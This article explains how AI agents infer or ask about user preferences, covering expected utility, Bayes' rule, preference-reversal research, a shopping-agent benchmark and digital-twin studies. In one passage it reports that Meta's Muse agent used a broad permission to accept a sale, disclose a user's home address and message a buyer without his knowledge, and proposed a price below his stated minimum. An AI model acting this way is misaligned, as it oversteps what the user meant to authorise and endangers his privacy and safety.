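# How AI agents can learn what a user wants: asking, inferring and the trade-off between them

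## What an agent needs to know about its user

An AI agent uses tools to act on a user's behalf, as well as answering in text. People use agents to book travel, buy things, and write documents and code, and almost all of these jobs involve details the user never mentioned. The agent can ask about them, which takes up the user's attention and may produce an unreliable answer. Or it can infer them from what the user has done before and what similar people want, but it may be wrong.

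Suppose Ana tells an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon, and the date is clear from the conversation. Her message still leaves open how much she will pay, whether she will accept a stop, what time she wants to leave, which airlines she avoids, whether the ticket has to be refundable and which of her cards to charge.

Ana's request is what she literally asked for, a flight to Lisbon. Her intent is the outcome she wanted, including the parts she left unsaid, such as arriving in time for whatever she plans to do there. An itinerary that leaves at dawn, has a nine-hour layover in Frankfurt and lands after midnight would fulfil her request but could fall far short of her intent. Her request is underspecified, meaning that several outcomes would satisfy it but she would not value them equally. Omitting a detail she is indifferent to does not make a request underspecified. If she does not care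 whether the ticket arrives as a PDF or in the airline's app, the agent can choose either.

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one outcome over another. Suppose there are only two flights, a cheap one with a stop and a more expensive direct one, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that Ana prefers the cheap flight and a 30% chance that she prefers the direct one. Because the agent has to act while it is still unsure, it also needs to know how much better the preferred flight is, which a ranking leaves out. A utility function includes this information by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose the right booking is worth 100 to Ana and the wrong one 40, since it still gets her to Lisbon. If the agent books the cheap flight without finding out more, the expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. For the direct flight it is 0.3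 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. The cheap flight is the better guess, but there is a 30% chance that it leaves Ana 60 points worse off than the direct flight would. If the wrong flight were worth 95 to her, the probabilities would be the same, but a wrong guess would lose her only 5 points and the choice would matter little.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same idea in general form in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of agents built on large language models. They write the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action, as π(a | s, h, p), where a is the action, s the state of the outside world, h the agent's internal state and p its representation of the user's preferences. Two customers can type Ana's sentence on the same morning, with the same fares on offer, and the right tickets for them may still differ because their preferences differ. The agent never observes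 those preferences directly, so p is an estimate.

### Why Ana cannot spell everything out

Ana could write a better request, but most people would rather book a flight themselves than spell out every detail of the trip. Suppose a trip has 20 open yes-or-no details, each equally likely to go either way and independent of the others. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the combinations that remain, so finding Ana's takes 20 questions.

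Good defaults help less than one might hope. If the agent can guess each of the 20 details of the trip with 90% confidence, and the details are still independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The agent does not need a perfect score, though, because many of the misses will be trivial.

The problem is manageable because real details are related. Someone travelling for work is more likely to want a refundable fare, a morning departure and the company card. In the extreme case, three yes-or-no facts (whether the trip is for work, whether Ana is paying and whether children are with her) would determine all 20 details. There would then be only eight possible combinations, and the agent could identify the right one with three questions. Real preferences are less predictable, so the agent would still have some doubt after three answers, but far less than if the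 20 details were unrelated.

An agent can also get by with knowing less about its user if it assumes that preferences have a simple form. *Acquiring User Preferences for Personal Agents* (Viappiani, Pu and Faltings, 2002) describes a user by a list of criteria with a weight on each. To score a flight, the system multiplies how badly the flight violates each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. It recommends the flight with the lowest total. Suppose the direct flight violates "keep it cheap" by one unit and the cheap flight violates "no stops" by one unit. If Ana's weight on price is 3 and her weight on stops is 2, the direct flight scores 3 and the cheap one scores 2, so the system recommends the cheap one. If her weights were swapped, it would recommend the direct flight.

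With 20 criteria, the agent has 20 weights to learn, even if there are millions of combinations. But a weighted sum can't represent a traveller who minds a stop only when it means changing terminals, unless someone adds that as a criterion. Viappiani and colleagues also pointed out that hardly anyone knows their own weights, such as 0.75 for price and 0.5 for time. One of their suggestions was to have the user rank two concrete products and infer the weights from the ranking.

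Even with patience, Ana could not have covered everything in her message, because some details occur to nobody until the work has begun. The fare might jump, for example, or the cheap flight might turn out to leave from the airport on the far side of the city.

### What changes when the system acts

Chatbots also receive underspecified requests, but the stakes are lower. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions and retrieve information, from agents, which also act for the user. If a chatbot guesses wrong about which flight Ana wants, she can read its suggestion and correct it before any money is spent. An agent may buy the ticket before she has a chance to check its guess.

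She may also be elsewhere while the agent works. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, keeps working on longer tasks while the app is closed and contacts the user to give updates or get a step approved, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Google's agent, Gemini Spark, also stays active after the user locks the phone or shuts the laptop, Android Authority reported. If the agent has a question while she is away, it has to wait for her answer, and the fare may be gone by then.

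*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a case where this went wrong. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and sent an automated "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb traced the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, but he had assumed the agent would check with him before accepting an offer or giving out his address.

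So Robb had consented once, in general terms, and his consent covered more than he meant it to. A permission is a statement about what the user wants, and it can be as underspecified as any request. With another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged. This was a different kind of failure, because Robb had stated his minimum and Muse didn't have to infer it. This is one man's experience with a new product, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Still, if a chatbot had misjudged Robb in the same way, it would have written a bad draft, but nobody would have shown up as a result.

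### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The agent's 70% for the cheap flight is a prior, its probability about the user before some piece of evidence comes in. Such a number might come from how travellers in Ana's position usually choose. The probability after the evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(direct | evidence) = P(evidence | direct) × P(direct) / P(evidence)

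For each hypothesis about Ana, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the agent can see Ana's calendar and finds a dinner in Lisbon on the evening of the flight, and that 60% of travellers who prefer the direct flight have an appointment that evening, against 20% of those who prefer the cheap one (both figures are invented). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the direct flight and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the cheap one. The posterior for the direct flight is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%, which leaves 44% for the cheap flight. The calendar entry has changed the agent's best guess from the cheap flight to the direct one. Booking the direct flight now has an expected value of about 74, against about 66 for the cheap one.

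The calculation is easier to see in odds. The agent began at 7 to 3 in favour of the cheap flight. The dinner is three times as likely if Ana prefers the direct flight, so the odds become 7 to 9. If dinners were equally common among both kinds of traveller, the entry would not be evidence for either preference, and the agent should stay at 70%.

The factor of three comes from the agent's assumptions about how people with different preferences live and behave, not from the calendar itself. If those assumptions are wrong, the posterior will be wrong too, however precisely the agent calculates it. Much of the difficulty in learning what people want lies in estimating the probability of the evidence given the preference. Without the calendar entry, Ana's agent would have only its original probabilities of 70 and 30 percent.

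Xu and colleagues similarly divide an agent's data about a user into historical data, which exist before the task starts and serve as a prior about the user, and interaction data, which arrive during the task and reflect what the user wants at that moment. An agent that relied only on historical data would book each trip like the last one, even when the user wanted something different.

### Statements and choices

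Evidence about preferences comes in two broad kinds. A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, as when a traveller writes "I hate layovers". A revealed preference is what their actual choices suggest they want, as when a traveller keeps paying extra for direct flights. The calendar entry fits neither description very well, since Ana was not choosing between flights when she agreed to dinner. Xu and colleagues use the looser terms explicit and implicit preferences, and their implicit category includes contextual cues of this sort.

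They observe that explicit statements are often highly informative but sparse. Some statements also report a constructed preference, which the person forms while answering the question or looking at the options. Behaviour is far more plentiful, and agents can learn from it using methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that assigns numbers to states or actions. But the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. Viappiani and colleagues gave the example of someone who often flies very early in the morning on business but would probably not appreciate a 5 a.m. departure for a holiday in Greece.

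The consumer assistants of autumn 2026 collect evidence of both kinds. Muse learns from conversations and, by Meta's description, can act on details that a person mentioned only once. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions have it update its files on users and their contacts every hour, analyse the day's conversations every night and try to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". Meta did not dispute these findings. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini Spark can use connected apps, chats, location and websites where the user is signed in, as well as Personal Intelligence, a feature that gives Gemini access to data in the person's other apps. Those connections are off by default, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* invites users to correct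 a poor response, for instance by telling Gemini that they prefer window seats. Revell's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for workplace tasks, connects to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint. ChatGPT more generally can remember preferences from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. These sources describe what the products collect, and an agent that has collected a lot about a user can still be wrong about her.

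Preference elicitation, the study of how to find out what people want, is much older than language models. It has roots in decision analysis, where an analyst interviews a client and puts numbers on outcomes before a big decision, and in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. By 2002, Viappiani and colleagues had ranked six families of methods by accuracy, arguing from how each one works. They put dialogue first, where the system proposes a flight and the user objects until something fits. Question forms came second, followed by methods that infer preferences from past likings, domain knowledge, similar users or demographic groups. Comparing the user with similar users ranked first for finding preferences the user had not expressed, which neither dialogue nor forms could do. Dialogue also took a long time, and the researchers thought people had grown so tired of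 filling in forms that many were likely to enter false data.

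## Why people's answers about their own preferences can mislead

The simplest way to find out which flight Ana prefers is to ask her. If she answers "the direct one", the agent can take that at face value only if four conditions are met. Ana must have had the preference before the agent asked. She must be able to report what drives her choices, not a plausible story about them. She must be able to express the preference in words or whatever form the question calls for. And her answer must still be true when the agent buys the ticket.

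Questionnaires rest on the same four premises. These premises are safe enough for many everyday details. If Ana says she wants an aisle seat, the agent should believe her. But psychologists and economists have found conditions in which the premises fail, and some of these closely resemble the situations in which an agent would most want to ask.

### Preferences that change with the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, so it was worth $3.95 on average. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, so it was worth $3.94 on average. The students first picked the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw each bet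 on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play it.

Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. This pattern, called a preference reversal, is inconsistent because people should want more money for the bet they would rather play. An agent would infer that these students preferred the safe bet if it learned from their choices, but the risky bet if it learned from their prices.

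Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people price a bet differently from how they choose between two. To name a price in dollars, the students started from the dollars they could win and adjusted downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The safe bet's $4 needed hardly any adjustment, but the risky bet's $16 needed a lot, and most people adjusted too little. Their prices for risky bets averaged $3.56 above the expected value, while their prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. When they chose between two bets, they had no such starting figure, and the odds counted for more.

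Carelessness can't explain the result, because random slips would produce reversals in both directions, yet 83% of the students never made the opposite one. Asking again would not have helped much either. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had faced nearly the same pair of bets in points, with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 or an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He chose the safe bet all three times, but each time he priced the risky bet higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safe one. If he traded according to his final answers, someone could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and hold neither bet, and the cycle could start again.

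He was one of 14 students who played for real money, after long instructions and with reminders of their earlier answers. Six always reversed their preference when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. The experimenters then interviewed 11 students and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only when they saw the trade that drained their points, and two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

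The effect extends beyond students and gambling. In *The Construction of Preference*, a review of this research, Slovic describes a version on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. In another experiment, people compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

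Something similar could happen to Ana. Suppose the cheap flight costs €120 and the direct one €200. She takes the cheap flight when the agent asks her to pick, but when it asks how much extra a direct flight would be worth to her, she says €100, which is more than the €80 difference. Both answers are sincere, but they call for different bookings.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as far as economics was concerned. Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and redesigned the experiment to address them. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Later, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had people compare both bets with a fixed sum of cash, which let them separate preferences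 that run in a circle from prices that disagree with choices. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and in the rest people's ranking of the bets depended on whether they were asked to choose between them or to price them.

### Constructed or discovered?

Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of recalling one they already had. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) applied this idea to shopping in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. They argued that people can process only so much information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them using whatever strategy suits the task.

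This claim is only about some decisions. Slovic had in mind options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Ana probably knows where she likes to sit if she flies every month, but before her first flight with a baby she may have no settled view on whether a stop would make the trip easier or harder.

Plott came to a different view, that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. This is his discovered preference hypothesis, the subject of *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. On this account, the students' prices were first attempts at an unfamiliar task. Results from two later teams support him. Slovic reports that they finally eliminated preference reversals by using market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

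That result doesn't settle whether people discovered a preference, because people who lose money by being inconsistent have a reason to become consistent, whichever bet they end up favouring. To show discovery, people who learned by different routes would need to arrive at the same preference. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepted that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but wrote that the theory survives because no alternative accomplishes as much.

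Both views give an agent reason to distrust Ana's first answer to an unfamiliar question, but they differ on what it should do next. If she already has a preference to discover, a few trips with feedback should bring it out. But if she constructs the preference as she answers, how the agent asks helps determine what she ends up wanting. Slovic describes a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about informed consent in medicine. MacLean argued that a doctor who explains the options is also helping to form the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

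### Shoppers who do not yet know what they want

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) based a test for shopping agents on this idea. They object that most such tests use an "expert user" who can answer any question about any feature of the product, so the best strategy is to ask her a lot of questions. But someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on the sole) and can't say how much of it she wants.

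CoPref, a model of a less expert user, uses a classification from information economics. A search feature is one the shopper can already judge, such as price or size, so a plain question is enough. With an experience feature, she knows what she likes when she sees it, so the agent has to show her examples. She lacks the knowledge to judge a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, so the agent has to explain it. Flights have credence features too. If the agent asks Ana whether she minds a self-transfer, her answer means little until she knows that she may have to collect her bags and check in again, and that she may have to buy a new ticket if the first flight is late.

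Let F be the set of all features that might matter and S_t the features on which the user has formed a preference by turn t. For an expert user, S_t = F from the start. A CoPref user starts with only a few features in S_t. The agent can add a search feature by bringing it up with any of the three methods, but it must use an example to add an experience feature and an explanation to add a credence feature. At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations only by the features in her final set. If she hasn't formed a preference about boot width, she may pass over the right pair even if the agent recommends it.

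To see whether real people resemble this model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style, participants could type a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after requesting and seeing examples, and in 75% after requesting an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't look up which features need explaining.

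For those percentages, the researchers counted any preference a person wrote down after getting help as a success, without checking whether it would last or predict a purchase. Some of the remaining cases may also have been successes, since a person who looks at six necklines and decides she doesn't care has learned something about her preferences. The sample was small, mostly young and recruited by word of mouth. Still, an ordinary form would have left these people to guess or skip the question.

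CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on the CoPref model, covers clothes, films and books. A language model simulates 100 users for each category, and every user has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk with the user for up to five turns before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, and the pair succeeds only if it is the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received every preference in advance. It found the target 27.6% of the time when it had to learn the preferences by talking with CoPref users, though it often stopped before using all five turns.

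Unformed preferences explain only part of that drop, because an agent can also fail to ask a user about preferences she could have stated. Comparing two of GPT-5.2's success rates separates these causes: 57.0% when users could answer every question, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features, so none unlocked any credence features. GPT-5.2 spent a fifth of its questions asking users to confirm what they had already said. Access to the user's past ratings did not significantly improve results for the two models that had it, but GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced the agent's descriptions of its example items with full catalogue descriptions.

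A real shopper might be happy with dozens of the 37,570 items in the clothing catalogue, but only one counts as correct, so scores on CoPref don't measure the share of customers who would leave satisfied. The researchers also inferred which features each user found easy or hard by applying a rule to purchase histories, without asking the people themselves. CoPref's users never forget a preference or change their minds, which makes the task easier than it would be in real life.

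The word "construct" is also slightly misleading here, because a CoPref user has a target item from the outset. The agent can change how much she knows about her preferences, but not the preferences themselves. This is closer to Plott's view than to Slovic's, in which a different question can produce a different preference. CoShop therefore measures how well an agent helps people work out what they want, but it can't detect whether an agent steers their preferences.

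### The reasons people give

Even if Ana has a settled preference, she may be wrong about why she has it. This matters when an agent applies her stated reasons to other decisions. Suppose she says she chose a direct flight to save time, but she really chose it because she dislikes changing planes. The agent may wrongly start booking tighter connections and earlier trains to save her time.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the one on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a related effect, choice blindness. They asked people which of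 two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one before handing it over. People missed most of the swaps and went on to explain why they had chosen the face they were given.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, objects to the usual sceptical reading. It argues that being wrong about what caused a decision, as the shoppers were, is different from being wrong about the decision process, and that introspection is only supposed to give access to the process. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back at a past event. These points are fair, but they only partly help an agent that asks for reasons, because the agent needs to know the causes to predict the next choice. A better defence of self-reports is that Nisbett and Wilson mostly picked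 situations where they expected people to be mistaken. Their studies show that such mistakes happen in ordinary judgements, but not how common they are.

In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known reply to the sceptics. They argued that the thoughts people voice during a task are good evidence, but that their later explanations of why they did something are much weaker, because by then they may be inferring the reason as an outside observer would. The stocking shoppers gave their explanations afterwards. By this standard, an agent would learn more from Ana's remarks as she looks at two itineraries ("that one gets in too late") than from a settings page that asks what she generally cares about.

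*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested the settings-page approach more directly. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work played a project manager at a technology company. They read about pairs of incoming requests and chose the one they would rather have AI help them draft a reply to. The 16 scenarios combined four factors: whether the request was urgent, took much effort to answer, came from an important sender and involved a routine or a new task. Each person made 15 comparisons (750 in all), then ranked the four factors by importance.

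The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly people favoured each scenario. In this model, a scenario of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). Effort correlated with these strengths at about 0.6 and urgency did not correlate with them, yet people ranked urgency first. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind more easily, and that "I need help with a deadline" sounds more professional than "I want to avoid the work".

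They then compared three ways of weighting the factors to predict the choices:

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Weights from people's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues' results support a milder claim than their conclusion that stated preferences "actively mislead" designers. Over 750 comparisons, the rankings predicted about nine fewer choices correctly than equal weights did, and about 27 fewer than the behavioural weights. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time, so none of the rules predicted much.

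The behavioural weights also had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues probably tested them on the same choices they used to fit them. They derived the weights from all 750 comparisons and describe no separate test data. For their machine-learning models, they did use cross-validation, which tests a model on data it has not seen. A logistic regression on the same four factors got 58.0% right, and the best model got 60.5%. With those figures, the lead over people's own rankings shrinks to between 0.3 and 2.8 percentage points.

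The inversion is less dramatic than it sounds. Urgency and effort were nearly tied in the survey, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The survey question was how important each factor was to an email being "worth drafting", and some people may have taken that to mean which emails deserve a reply, not which ones they would hand to an AI. People mentioned urgency in 66% of the reflections they wrote at the end, compared with 20% of the reasons they gave during the task, but the reflections were longer and listed nearly three times as many factors. Urgency's share of all the factors mentioned rose only from about 20% to 23%.

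The study still shows that the weight people said they gave urgency did not match their choices. That is a good reason to check a stated rule against behaviour, but not to stop asking. Because the choices were hypothetical, the study compares two kinds of answer, a general ranking and a reaction to a specific case. The reaction may be the better guide, but the experiment did not test it on emails that participants actually needed to write.

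### Finding the words or the number

People can also have tacit knowledge of what they like, meaning they know it but can't describe it. Ana might recognise within seconds that a hotel lobby suits her and still not know what to type into a box marked "preferred style". CoPref's experience features come close to this case, although some of the people who asked for examples may not have formed a preference yet. An observer can't easily tell whether someone has no preference or can't express one, but examples help in both cases.

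People also have difficulty answering with numbers, because they have to translate what they feel into the unit the question asks for. Slovic and others proposed that people give more weight to a feature that is already in that unit, so asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the dollars at stake. They tested this by replacing some of the cash prizes in the betting experiments with non-cash prizes, such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as one would expect if the match between dollar prizes and dollar answers caused some of them.

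People can express very different preferences depending on how they are asked. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. If someone wrote that the programme that saved more lives would have to cost less than its actual $55 million, the researchers inferred that they would choose the cheaper one at the real price. By that measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his co-authors thought that people who are asked to choose pick the option that is better on the most important feature, because that is easy to justify, while filling in a number makes them trade one feature against another.

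An agent that asks Ana to rate the importance of price from 1 to 10 is asking her to translate her preference into a number. She doesn't have to do this if the agent asks her to rank two real products instead, as Viappiani and colleagues suggested. But the format still affects her answer, because a straight choice tends to exaggerate the importance of whichever feature matters most to her.

### When the answer has to survive a purchase

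Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, which is usually less. It is a particular worry in contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something like cleaner air or a protected wetland in an imagined market. Respondents can name a generous sum because they don't have to pay it. Ana might sincerely tell her agent that she would pay €40 more for a flight with lower emissions, then choose the cheaper fare when she sees both on the screen.

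Slovic argues that people rarely have a stable value for a wetland to begin with, so the figure they give in these surveys depends heavily on the context. In one experiment he reports, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. They tended to choose the air but put the higher price on the computer, and 41% did both, reversing their preference. Cleaner air is easier to defend as a choice, while a computer has a familiar price. An agent that asks about noble causes should likewise expect answers that lean toward what is easier to defend.

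Raising the stakes does not make people's answers fully reliable. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed their preferences even with real money at risk. When another researcher put the cash on the desk in front of people and increased the possible losses, the rate of reversals fell somewhat, but many remained. So even if hypothetical bias disappeared, Ana's answer could still depend on how the agent asked the question.

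An answer can also go out of date. When Ana said "the cheap one, please", the cheaper option saved €80 and had a two-hour stop. If the agent finds an hour later that the saving has shrunk to €15 or the stop has grown to six hours, her answer doesn't cover the new choice. Matt Robb's "always allow" permission failed in a similar way. An agent can avoid much of this problem by waiting to ask until it knows the actual fare and layover, provided Ana is there to answer.

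## How well interviews and questionnaires predict a person's choices

Preference reversals and mistaken reasons show that people's answers can mislead, but not how often they do. To study this, several teams have given a language model some of a person's answers and had it predict others. Researchers often call such a model of one person a digital twin. If a twin built from 500 of Ana's survey answers can't predict whether she would take the cheap flight, an agent has little reason to ask her 500 questions.

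### Measuring against a person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so we shouldn't expect a model to match all of a person's answers. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. Suppose someone repeats 80% of her answers when she retakes a survey two weeks later, and a model matches 68% of her original answers. The model's normalised accuracy is then 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

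A model with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 may have captured much less than 85% of what sets Ana apart from other people. Suppose 70% of travellers like her prefer the cheap flight, and travellers repeat their choice 85% of the time. An agent that books the cheap flight for everyone is right 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.85, or 0.82, even though it has learned nothing about any individual traveller.

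The score can exceed 1. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and her lapses are random, her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so it will score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

Much of the case for interviews rests on *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked a fixed list of questions about their lives and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions. Participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a US survey of attitudes and backgrounds, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games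 with real money at stake. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each participant and had it predict that person's answers to 150 GSS questions. They withheld the answers it was predicting and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The last column below shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

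| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study had lower scores of 0.74 for demographics, 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews and surveys together. In both versions, the demographic score is only slightly higher than the score for predicting the most common answer for everyone, which is in the first row of the table.

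A fairer measure uses the first row, the most common answer, as the baseline. The participants' own consistency is 20.2 percentage points higher. Demographics close about a twentieth of that gap, interviews close half, and interviews and surveys together close two-thirds. On this evidence, interviews and questionnaires do help predict a person's choices.

In the economic games, however, the interview and survey answers did not reduce the model's error. Participants made choices such as how far to trust another player and how much to put into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with only demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Guessing the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, which left some room for improvement, but not much. The earlier version's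 normalised score for the games was 0.66, well below its score for the GSS.

Park and colleagues trace the failure to predictions that were too close to the choices that would earn the most money. They suggest that an interview may bring out the values people express without showing how they act on them once money or reputation is involved. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before that, but revised the paper afterwards.)

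### Five hundred questions and a weak correlation

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers built digital twins of people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about topics such as personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including how willing they were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a job. They also gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it respond to the same studies as that person.

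Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 using demographics alone, 0.734 using no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation across participants between the twins' answers and people's real ones. This shows whether people with higher predicted scores also tend to have higher real scores. The average correlation was 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for no information. The 500 answers helped to distinguish people, but the correlation was still weak, and the researchers compare it to the one between height and intelligence.

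### How both results can be true

A model's predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given their full profiles predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second predicts which person gives the higher rating.

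The first version of the interview study also reported a correlation much higher than 0.20, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each participant, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across participants for each question. A correlation across questions can be high just because everybody agrees with some statements more than others.

Patterns that most people share are still useful to an agent. If nearly everyone dislikes leaving at 5 a.m., the agent should assume that Ana does too, but it doesn't need to interview her to learn that. An interview is worthwhile because it shows where she differs from other people. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) isolated these differences in four public datasets, including the one from the 19 studies, by subtracting the average answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers.

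People in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues separate stable deviations from noise. About 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. A general profile was therefore a poor substitute for asking people about the specific topic.

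In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the interview study, however, the model beat the most common answer by 10 points or more once it had an interview or survey answers. The subject of the questions may explain some of the difference. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific variance, but on 29 questions about other things they recovered less than 1%. The GSS contains many questions about attitudes, which suits a model that has been given a person's other attitudes. The two studies' results are more consistent for behaviour, since interviews and surveys didn't help with the economic games either.

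### What a richer profile adds

Ahn and colleagues found that, in the data from the 19 studies, the model could account for 0.1% of the variance in people's deviations when it had no profile of them. This rose to 2.2% with demographics and was still only 4.4% with all 500 answers.

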